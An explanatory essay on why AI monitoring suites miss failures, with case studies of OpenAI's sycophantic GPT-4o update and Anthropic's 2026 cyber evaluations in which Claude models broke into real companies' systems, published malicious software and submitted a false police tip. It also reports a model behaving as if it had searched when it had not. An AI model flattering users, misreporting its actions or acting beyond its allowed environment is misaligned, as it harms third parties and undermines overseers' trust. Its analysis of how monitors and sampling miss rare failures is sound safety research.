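# Finding the failures that a planned AI monitoring suite would miss

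## How a failure can escape every planned check

Before a company releases an AI system, its staff plan how they will detect failures. They choose tests to run before release and metrics to track afterwards, set the levels that trigger an alarm, and appoint people to read the results. Together, these make up the system's monitoring suite. The staff have to guess which failures are worth checking for. A failure they did not think of, or measured badly, can continue for weeks after release while every reading looks normal.

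Four methods can help a team look for such failures in advance: the pre-mortem, hazard analysis, metric red-teaming and the coverage audit. Pre-mortems and hazard analysis originated outside AI. Much of the evidence about them comes from engineering, medicine and large software services, so its relevance to AI has to be argued case by case.

### What a monitoring suite contains

The developer first tests the model by giving it a fixed set of prompts or tasks and scoring the responses. It also has experts attack the model in search of bad behaviour, which is called red-teaming. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, the pre-release tests are proxies for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI compares the scores with thresholds it set beforehand and considers them alongside expert red-teaming and outside evaluations.

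After pre-release evaluations, developers often try a model with a few users. In 2026 OpenAI ran such a trial among its own staff, using a model built to work alone for long periods. OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that this limited use exposed failures its existing pre-release evaluations had missed. The company paused access and built new evaluations from what it had seen. It also added a monitor that follows the whole course of a task, whereas earlier controls had looked at single actions, and then restored limited access.

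After release, automated monitors do most of the checking. Some count errors or slow responses. Others are classifiers, programs that sort conversations into acceptable and suspect. Human reviewers read a share of the conversations the classifiers flag. The last part of the suite is incident reports, which can come from employees, users who file support tickets, regulators or journalists. OpenAI lists all of these among its channels for detecting safety incidents.

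Even in services with automated monitors, people detect many of the failures. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan et al., 2025) covers incidents at Microsoft's generative AI services from June 2020 to February 2024. Engineers, customers and other people reported 38.3% of them, compared with 13.7% at the company's other cloud services. Part of the gap exists because almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview. But many of the monitors were also adapted from ones built for other kinds of service, and it was often users who noticed when a model's output was bad. The figures describe one company and are nearly three years old.

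Workshop participants told Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) that it is often unclear "what exactly to monitor and how" after an AI system is released. Their report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, draws on 87 papers and three workshops with practitioners. It sorts monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure stays reliable, how people interact with it, its security, its compliance with rules, and its large-scale effects.

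### What makes a failure a blind spot

A failure is a blind spot for a monitoring suite if the suite's readings, and what staff do about them, would be the same whether or not the failure occurred. The comparison is between two imagined releases that are alike except that the failure happens in one of them.

The same idea can take the form of probabilities. Let F stand for "the failure occurs" and A for "someone takes the action that the failure calls for". The suite is wholly blind to F when

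P(A | F) = P(A | not F).

Most real failures escape the suite only partly. Action is slightly more likely when the failure is present than when it is absent, and the difference between those two probabilities measures how well the suite detects the failure.

An alarm that goes off every hour is as useless as one that never goes off, because neither alarm's reading changes when the failure occurs. A failure is a blind spot only if every check in the suite misses it. OpenAI's evaluations missed the failures of its long-running model, but those failures were not blind spots, because the suite also included the limited trial, and staff acted on what they saw there.

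A failure that everyone now knows about may still have been a blind spot while the harm could be prevented. If the first sign of the failure was a newspaper story about an injured user, then for as long as anyone could have prevented the injury, the suite's readings were the same as they would have been without the failure.

### Four kinds of blind spot

The simplest way for a failure to escape is for the suite to have no metric that measures it. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 model developed a habit of using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) call this "calculator hacking" in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, and OpenAI was not tracking it when the model was released. Such gaps are likely wherever developers rely on published tests. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*,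 Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% evaluate only predefined, known risks.

A metric is misleading when it gives good results while the failure continues. Developers often track how frequently a model refuses harmful requests. A model that has learned the typical wording of the test prompts could refuse all of them and still help a user who phrases the same request differently. Yu and colleagues make the related point that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops named Goodhart's law as a major obstacle. Under this law, a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control.

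A weak or late signal appears too rarely in the sample, or too late to act on. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a user who asked ChatGPT for a spreadsheet macro to delete selected data. The request was ambiguous, and the model wrote code that removed entire rows. The mistake became apparent only when the user ran the macro and came back to report that all the data was gone.

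The remaining kind is the ignored signal, a warning that nobody reads or that somebody overrules. In *Detection Is Better Than Cure*, Ganatra, Parayil and colleagues (2023) studied the monitors of more than 300 Microsoft cloud services. At a few services, more than half of the monitors were "non-actionable", meaning that engineers investigated fewer than 10% of their alerts. Decision-makers can also hear a warning and overrule it, as OpenAI did with some testers' misgivings before its GPT-4o update of April 2025. One workshop participant told Rao and colleagues that it was unclear what the plan was once someone detected an anomaly.

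It is hard to say how common each kind is in AI systems. The nearest figures come from Ganatra and colleagues, who analysed 579 repairs that Microsoft teams made to their monitoring after incidents in 2022. In more than 40% of cases, the problem was a missing metric, as no relevant monitor had existed. In another 30%, a monitor existed but had the wrong logic or lacked the data it needed. About 27% of the incidents that monitors missed led to outages or other effects on customers.

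These proportions come from ordinary cloud software and are biased by how the researchers chose their cases. The sample includes only incidents that led to a repair to the monitoring, so it would seldom contain failures that nobody noticed or cases where a monitor worked but went unread. Ganatra and colleagues also count an alert as false if engineers did not investigate it, even if the warning was correct.

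### The arithmetic of a weak signal

Suppose a failure affects 1 conversation in 10,000 and a developer samples 5,000 conversations at random. Each sampled conversation has a 0.9999 chance of being free of the failure, and all 5,000 are free of it with probability 0.9999^5000, or about 61%. The chance of sampling at least one case is therefore

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^5000 ≈ 39%.

Someone still has to recognise the case. Developers usually hand the reading to a judge, a second language model that grades conversations. If the judge recognises 80% of cases, the chance that any one conversation produces a recognised case drops to 0.8 × 0.0001 = 0.00008, and the overall chance to

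1 − (1 − 0.00008)^5000 ≈ 33%.

Two times in three, the review finds no cases, just as it would if the model had no such fault. A product that handles 10 million conversations a day would still produce about 1,000 cases daily.

| Conversations sampled | Chance of at least one case, perfect judge | Chance with a judge that recognises 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 39% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 55% |
| 30,000 | 95% | 91% |
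| 100,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

It follows from the formula that, for a 95% chance of including at least one failure, a sample has to be about three times the average number of conversations per failure. Here, with one failure per 10,000 conversations, the sample would need about 30,000.

A single case may not be enough, because one odd conversation looks like an accident. If reviewers need ten cases before they see a pattern, they need a sample of about 157,000 conversations for a 95% chance of drawing ten, even with a perfect judge. Williams and colleagues included a similar requirement in their study. They took real conversations with an older model, had a new model write the next response, and searched the results for misbehaviour. For the check on real traffic after release, they assumed that their audit would notice any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times.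 They allowed for up to ten new kinds and accepted a 5% risk of missing one. With about 700,000 conversations, they could count on finding only failures that affect at least roughly 1 conversation in 35,000. They also point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would be unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. By the formula above, the chance of even one case is under 10%.

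All of this assumes that the sample is drawn at random from everything the product does, which is rarely true. Williams and colleagues had to exclude conversations with file attachments, business customers' traffic and several other categories. If a failure happens only when a user attaches a file, sampling more of the other conversations will never reveal it. The suite then has no metric for that failure, even if it appeared to have one with a weak signal.

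The 80% figure can mislead in a similar way, because the judge's misses may not be spread randomly over the cases. A judge may fail to understand one kind of misbehaviour and miss every instance of it. Sheahan compared three generations of OpenAI models as judges and found that the newer ones detected misbehaviour better. She considered the oldest, which had been a leading model about a year earlier, not capable enough for the job.

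False alarms make real failures even easier to miss. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, it will raise about 50 false flags in the sample of 5,000, against an average of 0.4 real ones. A reviewer who checks 50 false flags in every round will be tempted to stop checking, and would then miss the rare real failure.

One remedy is to sample more heavily where misbehaviour is more likely and then correct the estimate for the uneven sampling, as Williams and colleagues suggest for rare failures. This requires some idea of where to look, which the methods for finding blind spots are meant to supply.

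### Four ways of looking

In a pre-mortem, a team assumes that its plan has already failed. Each member writes an account of what went wrong, as though looking back some months after the release.

In hazard analysis, analysts start with the system's design, work through it in a fixed order, and ask how the system could lead to harm, including when every part works as intended. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a form of hazard analysis that focuses on unsafe commands and faulty feedback between the parts.

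In metric red-teaming, testers ask how a system could score well on a metric even though the quality it is meant to measure is poor or absent. They then try to produce that behaviour.

A coverage audit compares a list of failure modes with the metrics in the suite. For each failure, the auditors ask which metric would change if it happened and whether that metric works. If a failure is missing from the list, the audit doesn't check whether any metric would detect it.

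### What would show that a method worked

Any of these exercises will produce a long list of worries. To credit a method with catching a blind spot, someone has to show that the failure was real, that the planned suite had no working check for it, and that people using the method identified it before it caused harm. A failure is real if it happened or if testers reproduced it in the actual system. Showing that the suite lacked a working check requires a copy of the suite from before the exercise, because a team that has just thought of a failure will easily believe it would have noticed it anyway. The prediction also has to be specific, such as "the assistant will claim it searched the web when it only did a calculation", because "the assistant may mislead users" fits almost any later incident.

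The number of failure modes a workshop lists is the weakest evidence that it found failures the suite would miss. If one workshop lists 80 and another lists 40, the first may have been more thorough, or it may have split the same worries into more items. We also can't tell from the count how many of the 80 could happen, or how many the suite already covered.

Reconstruction after an incident is somewhat better, because the failure is real and the records often show clearly that the suite missed it. Analysts apply the method to the system as it was at the time and see whether it identifies the known failure. The weakness of this approach is hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to judge it more foreseeable than it was.

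Hindsight makes a method look more effective in a reconstruction than it is. Analysts who know the answer look longer at the part of the system that failed, read vague results as matches, and know to stop once they find the failure. Suppose a hazard analysis yields 200 scenarios, one of which resembles the accident. That scenario stands out afterwards, but a team with time to deal with only ten would have had to pick it from the 200 beforehand, and the reconstruction does not test whether they would have. People also have more reason to publish a reconstruction in which their method succeeds, which adds to the bias. A fairer trial would include systems that never failed, without telling the analysts which ones they were.

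Calculator hacking is an example of this kind of evidence. Williams and colleagues ran their automated audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1 and concluded that it would have found the behaviour before the real release. Hindsight is less likely to bias a program than a person if the program's instructions contain no hint, but the researchers already knew that this release contained a problem. They call the result limited evidence because it rests on a single, relatively common behaviour.

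Planted failures avoid much of this. Someone puts a known fault into a system, without telling the people who will search for faults, and counts how often they find it and how often they miss it. This method only covers faults that somebody could think of planting.

The strongest evidence is a prediction that people record in advance and later confirm. Williams and colleagues registered forecasts for the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. On 20 April, after the release, they replaced these with forecasts from an improved procedure, and they did not look at the results from real use until 21 April. On average, the forecasts were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as in the previous model. They were more accurate than estimates from OpenAI's existing tests on difficult prompts, but the margin shrank once the researchers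 corrected errors found after seeing the results, and they warn against treating that comparison as confirmed. Their largest miss was calculator hacking, for which they forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and found 35.2. A reconstruction after the fact would be unlikely to expose an error of that size, because the people doing it would know the answer from the start.

Those forecasts concerned failures already on OpenAI's list. For failures outside it, the researchers predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in ChatGPT above their threshold of about 1 conversation in 35,000. Their audit of real conversations after the release found none, but it would also have found none if it could not recognise a new kind of failure. The prediction therefore relies on the assumption that the audit detects anything that appears ten times, and the main evidence for that assumption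 is the reconstruction of calculator hacking.

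## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version was markedly sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them whether or not they were right. The update had passed a review with several layers. The fullest account of that review is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release. Seven months later, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) added details from a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The two accounts mostly agree but differ on what the testers said before the launch.

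### Release and rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained almost at once about absurd praise. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". According to OpenAI, the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Staff monitored early use over the weekend and by Sunday could see that the model was misbehaving. That night they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

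The previous version, from late March, was also sycophantic, though less so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. In March he and other leaders had received a wave of emails from people who felt that the chatbot understood them as no person ever had, and he had asked staff to look into it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to the March version anyway, because it did not want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI had left the milder sycophancy in place for about a month, but it reacted within days when the problem got worse.

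The reporters also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. The April update was live for only about four days, and the reporters do not link the cases to it.

### What each layer of the review measured

OpenAI's offline evaluations are fixed sets of prompts that test maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The company treats the scores as a proxy for how useful people will find the model. For the April update, the results "generally looked good", including those for behaviour. None of the evaluations used to decide on releases specifically tested for sycophancy. A model can do well on a personality test and still be sycophantic if none of the test's prompts gives it something foolish to agree with.

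The safety evaluations, which could block a launch, mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. They also covered answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to stop a release. The update did well on safety. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that engineers had narrowed many candidate versions down to the handful with the highest scores on intelligence and safety. Those scores may have been accurate, but evaluations focused on malicious users and high-stakes questions could miss a model that flatters someone who asks for an opinion on a business plan.

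OpenAI red-teams frontier models and tests them for severe risks such as cyberattacks or bioweapons. It also red-teams risky new kinds of product. OpenAI expected the April update to be "fairly subtle", and its account gives no red-team findings for the update. A red team with a broad brief might have noticed the flattery, but nothing suggests that one looked for it.

Before each launch, experienced model designers also talk with the new model in sessions OpenAI calls "vibe checks". The designers know the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave, and they judge whether the model feels right in use. Some said this update felt slightly off.

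Accounts differ on how specific that warning was. OpenAI says that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in the hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. A member of the Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, was more specific, telling Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the model was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never entered the formal review. But OpenAI's account makes its decision look more reasonable, because a vague unease is much easier to discount than a fault that staff had already named and opened a channel to discuss.

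The last layer was an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of responses, and patterns of use. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the rate at which users came back had become an important measure for the product team.

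### How the training went wrong

After training a model on large amounts of data, OpenAI fine-tunes it on examples of good responses and then applies reinforcement learning. The model responds to prompts, several reward signals score its responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the response. Their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves.

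The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Changes that pass individually can fail in combination. Suppose, as an invented example, that a flattering answer scores 1 point less than a frank one under the old rewards, and that each of three changes narrows the gap by 0.4 points. With any one change, the flattering answer still scores 0.6 points less, but with all three it scores 0.2 points more, and training begins to favour it. Engineers who test the changes one at a time will at most see a somewhat smaller penalty for flattery, and will miss the reversal.

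OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report less tentatively that the teams that examined the update found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert similarly suspects that OpenAI trained a model to predict the thumbs ratings and that this reward proved too easy to exploit. OpenAI also says that memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect. Its account includes no results from retraining the model without the thumbs reward, so it remains uncertain how much that reward contributed.

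### Why the A/B test shared the error

OpenAI trained the model partly to increase users' approval, and then measured that approval in the A/B test. If people tend to reward flattery, that tendency distorts both the training and the test.

Suppose users approve of 70% of frank replies and 76% of flattering ones, and an update raises the share of flattering replies from 10% to 30%. Approval then rises from 70.6% to 71.8%. With 100,000 rated replies for each version, the standard error of the difference is about 0.2 percentage points, so the gain of 1.2 points is very unlikely to be due to chance. Now suppose the new version also gives bad advice in 2% of replies, and one in ten of the users who receive it notices and withdraws approval. This lowers approval by less than 0.2 points, so the worse model still scores higher, and a larger test would only make the company more confident that it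 is better.

Lambert quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the response, especially if that person is the user. In both thumbs ratings and A/B tests, users judge responses to their own prompts, whereas an outside reader would have less reason to favor a response that flatters the user.

Users returning often doesn't prove that the product is doing them good either. In late 2024, researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The finding does not show that heavy use caused these outcomes, because lonely people may simply use chatbots more.

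The public quickly objected to a model that the test users had liked. One possible reason is that the complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may differ from the average test participant. They could also write down what bothered them, which users can't do with a thumbs-up or a return visit. OpenAI blamed an excessive focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That should help with users who tire of flattery over time, but not with those who keep enjoying it.

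### Three kinds of blind spot at once

OpenAI's release process had no metric for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while" and the Model Spec explicitly discouraged the behaviour. The company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but this work was not yet part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that OpenAI was already developing sycophancy tests, and that its competitor Anthropic had built one in 2022.

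User approval was a misleading metric because it rose as the model got worse. Decision-makers also ignored a signal when they overruled the testers' unease. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, calls it "the biggest miss" that decision-makers trusted automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks.

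I think the missing metric was the more basic fault, because a clear rise in a sycophancy score would have given decision-makers a reason to distrust the approval figures and a measurement to support the testers' impression. Monitoring after release also had a gap. OpenAI's investigations team searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, which may help explain why the milder March version remained available.

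### What the four methods might have found

All of the following is hindsight, which flatters every one of the methods.

A coverage audit is the method most likely to have revealed this gap. If someone had listed each rule in the Model Spec with the evaluation that tested it, the list would have shown no evaluation for sycophancy. The rules were written before the failure, and matching them to evaluations takes little imagination, so hindsight distorts this judgment less than it distorts those about the other methods. But we don't know how many other rules also lacked evaluations, so we can't tell whether sycophancy would have stood out. Some staff also already knew of the gap and were working on it, so an audit would have helped mainly if it had made that work more urgent.

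Metric red-teaming suits the approval figures. A tester asked how a model could get more thumbs-up without being more useful would probably have thought of flattery early, since researchers had warned about it for years. The tester could then have instructed the existing model to flatter people and asked paid raters to compare it with the normal version. If the raters had preferred the flattering version, OpenAI would have known before launch that a good approval score did not rule out sycophancy.

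A hazard analysis could have shown how the release decision was structured. An analyst who diagrammed the feedback managers relied on would have seen that user approval was used twice, as a reward in training and as a test of the result. The diagram would also have shown that testers could report a problem but had no agreed power to stop the release. In early April, though, these would have been a few connections among many, and they might not have stood out.

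A pre-mortem asks people to assume that a failure has happened and explain it, which might have led the testers to state their worry more plainly. Since staff had been discussing sycophancy, someone would plausibly have written it down. But OpenAI might not have held a pre-mortem, because it regarded the update as minor. It now says that there is no such thing as a "small" launch. This may be the more useful lesson, because none of the four methods helps with a release that nobody thinks is worth the effort of using them.

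### Whether to launch on a hunch

Even with a complete list of gaps, OpenAI would still have had to decide whether to release the update. It had respectable reasons to go ahead, since the offline results were good, the people who had tried the model liked it, and the contrary evidence was some experts' subjective impressions. OpenAI builds its models for users and was reluctant to set their apparent preference aside on that basis. Lambert is sympathetic. By his estimate, the review produced hundreds of signals, almost all of them favourable. Models that feel strange are also common in AI development, and researchers learn to trust measurements over gut feelings.

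How much the feeling should have counted depends on how often testers have it about models that turn out fine. Suppose 1 update in 20 has a serious behavioural fault, and testers report unease about 70% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. After such a report, the chance of a fault is

(0.05 × 0.70) / (0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.20) ≈ 16%.

If testers are uneasy about 60% of sound updates, the figure is only about 6%, barely above where it started. OpenAI's account doesn't include the testers' record on earlier updates, so outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth. A developer could easily keep such a record. Whatever the true figure was, the good A/B result should not have lowered it for sycophancy, because a sycophantic model does at least as well on that test as a frank one.

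OpenAI describes its choice as either launching or withholding the update. It could also have delayed for a few days, asked the testers for the conversations that had bothered them, and written prompts to measure how often the behaviour occurred. This would have taken little effort compared with a rollback.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI concluded that launching the update had been "the wrong call". It promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to acting on qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good, which directly addresses its decision to overrule its testers. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase for users willing to give feedback before release, better offline and A/B tests, and fuller release notes.

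*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) later provided the rule-by-rule check. It published 596 prompts on 225 "focus areas", which are clauses of the Model Spec that matter for behaviour. An automated grader reads each response together with the Spec and a short note on what compliance means in that case. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%, but part of the difference is because GPT-4o predates some of the rules.

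The set covers every policy section on text conversations, but it averages fewer than three prompts per clause. If a clause had three prompts and an update raised the failure rate on each from 10% to 30%, the old version would fail at least one prompt 27% of the time and the new version 66% of the time. A reviewer who saw one failure in three could therefore conclude little about whether the model had changed. Guo and Wolfe call the picture "low-resolution" and rely on other evaluations for detail. A check like this would have given sycophancy a test in April 2025, but it might not have caught the update.

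### Published results since the rollback

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with GPT-5, includes sycophancy results for the model, which replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default in August 2025. On a fixed set of messages, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main chat model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests, the chat model's rate of sycophancy was 69% lower than GPT-4o's among free users and 75% lower among paying users. OpenAI got the A/B figures by assessing a random sample of responses for sycophancy instead of asking whether users liked them. The A/B test in April had not included this kind of assessment.

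But OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. If the grader used for the reward resembled the one used for the published results, the model may have learned to avoid whatever those graders detect, and the reward and the test would again share their errors. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, accepts that subtler flattery is an improvement for now but warns that such training could teach models to flatter without people noticing.

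The commercial pressure remained. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by year-end, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

Later system cards focus on related problems. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes work with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. OpenAI then added mental health and emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT, to its standard pre-release tests. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), both models did slightly worse than their predecessors on the offline test of emotional reliance. OpenAI now had a score for this behaviour and considered it, but released both models despite the decline. It noted that the Instant model still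 did better than a version from August, and that the Thinking model had improved in early measurements on real traffic.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), on GPT-5.2, gives a rate of deception in real traffic, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) introduces long simulated conversations about mental health and emotional reliance. Neither lists sycophancy among its safety evaluations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) comes close with a test in which a patient's own diagnosis can sway the model's answer, but the score measures how well a monitor detects that influence from the model's reasoning, not how often the diagnosis sways the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has no heading for sycophancy, and the safety and health sections of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cover emotional reliance but not sycophancy. None of these related measures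 would necessarily detect a model praising a bad idea such as the soggy cereal cafe.

OpenAI does seem to test for sycophancy, since *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) mentions targeted assessments of "truthfulness and sycophancy" among the company's evaluations. Without the results, outsiders have to run their own tests. *SpecEval* (2025) did this for 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found consistent discrepancies between the models' behaviour and their developers' published guidelines. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Alan Chan of the research organisation GovAI proposes a simpler remedy: for every behaviour in its spec, a developer's system card should either report an evaluation or explain why there is none. Under that rule, the GPT-5.6 card would have needed an entry on sycophancy.

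## Anthropic's 2026 tests that reached real systems

In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, discovered that some of its safety tests had done damage outside the company. Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during exercises that should have had no internet access. Anthropic later found a second, less serious group of cases, in which models took unintended actions on real websites. In one, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

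### The break-ins

The tests measured how good a model is at hacking. Each was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve secret information from another machine. An outside company, Irregular, ran the environments. The prompts told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access. But Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open, and neither company knew.

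*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) gives the fullest account, covering four incidents over seven runs. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company, which shared its name with the exercise's fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems ran it before the repository removed it about an hour later. An internal research model and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 each broke into third-party systems in a single run. The runs lasted 10 to 34 hours.

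Anthropic had left out the safeguards that block hacking in its released models because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. The company acknowledges that this is safe only if the environment is properly contained.

### How Anthropic found them

None of Anthropic's alarms led it to the break-ins. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. Anthropic began checking its own tests on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

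The search was quick because Anthropic already had the evidence in transcripts of the models' reasoning and actions, which it had seldom read with this question in mind. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that staff monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The company had been expanding its monitoring of AI agents that work inside Anthropic, but that effort missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

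Reading a sample of the runs was unlikely to reveal the problem. The three incidents found in July involved 6 of 141,006 runs. If reviewers had read a random 5% of the runs, they would have had a 1 − 0.95^6, or about 26%, chance of seeing at least one of the six. They would also have had to recognise the problem in an exercise where the assigned task was to attack systems.

Even the July search missed a case, because the AI agent Anthropic used to find the relevant transcripts overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff found these tests in August while collecting material for METR, an independent evaluator, and one of them contained the Opus 4.6 incident. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts for traces of an internet connection, such as public internet addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that contained any. This wider search found the same four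 incidents and nothing else as severe. It was also better designed, because it did not rely on first identifying which tests had internet access.

### The false tip and other website cases

Anthropic next looked for milder cases, including in tests where it had given models internet access on purpose. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four groups of cases, in which Claude ran commands on an outside server, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that required a token or a fee, or got around limits on its tool for fetching webpages. Some of the sites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the break-ins.

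Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, submitted the police tip on 18 July. Anthropic had asked it to invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. One page was on a police site about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in its form as someone who might have information. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the site's records show that the tip was marked as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police.

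CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October. That was 81 days after the tip. The police objected that the company had not informed them for months (Landymore, 2026, *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*). Most of the delay seems to have come before Anthropic noticed the tip. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) says the company took more than two months to discover it, which would leave less than three weeks between discovering the tip and telling the police.

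| Case | When it happened | What led to its discovery | Time until Anthropic knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by early Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | Collecting transcripts for METR | About seven months |
| Three other break-ins | From April 2026 | OpenAI's disclosure | About three months for the earliest |
| False police tip | 18 July 2026 | Widened transcript review | More than two months |

Anthropic's review started only five days after the tip, but it began with cyber evaluations and looked for the most severe incidents first. That order was sensible, but it left the tip undiscovered for weeks. The tip did little harm because the tip site's own handling kept it from investigators, not because of anything Anthropic did. The low impact in these cases is therefore weak evidence of how much harm the same behaviour could do on another site.

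### An assumption that nobody checked

The hacking tests were safe only as long as the models could not reach the outside world. Anthropic wrote in August that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", which was the configuration of the test environment. It had no reliable procedure for checking that configuration before a test. The transcripts and network logs could have shown that the configuration was wrong, but only if someone looked at them after a model had used the outside connection.

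The tests had no metric for whether the model was reaching real systems, because staff thought they already knew what it would show. The score in a capture-the-flag exercise records whether the model found the flag, so it could be entirely accurate while the model was inside a real company's database. A better measure of hacking skill would not have helped. This kind of gap is harder to notice than a bad metric, because even user approval, which misled OpenAI about GPT-4o, produced a number that someone could question.

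One false assumption can also undermine several checks at the same time. Because the environment was supposedly sealed, Anthropic could leave out the usual safeguards, tell the models that they had no internet access, and treat a full review of the transcripts as unnecessary. Suppose, as an invented example, that three independent checks each miss 10% of dangerous actions. All three then miss only 0.1³, or 0.1%. But if all three fail whenever the environment is open, and it is open in 2% of tests, the share that escapes is

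0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 2.1%,

which is about 21 times as high. A fourth check that relies on the same assumption can't bring the figure below 2%. Testing whether the environment is sealed can.

Testing whether an environment can reach the internet is also easier than searching for runs in which a model did so. Reviewers had to find a handful of runs among more than 141,000, whereas trying to connect could have revealed an open environment even if no model had ever used the connection. The test would need to be thorough, though. In the Mythos 5 case the route to the internet was indirect, so a simple attempt from the model's own machine might have failed and wrongly suggested that the environment was closed.

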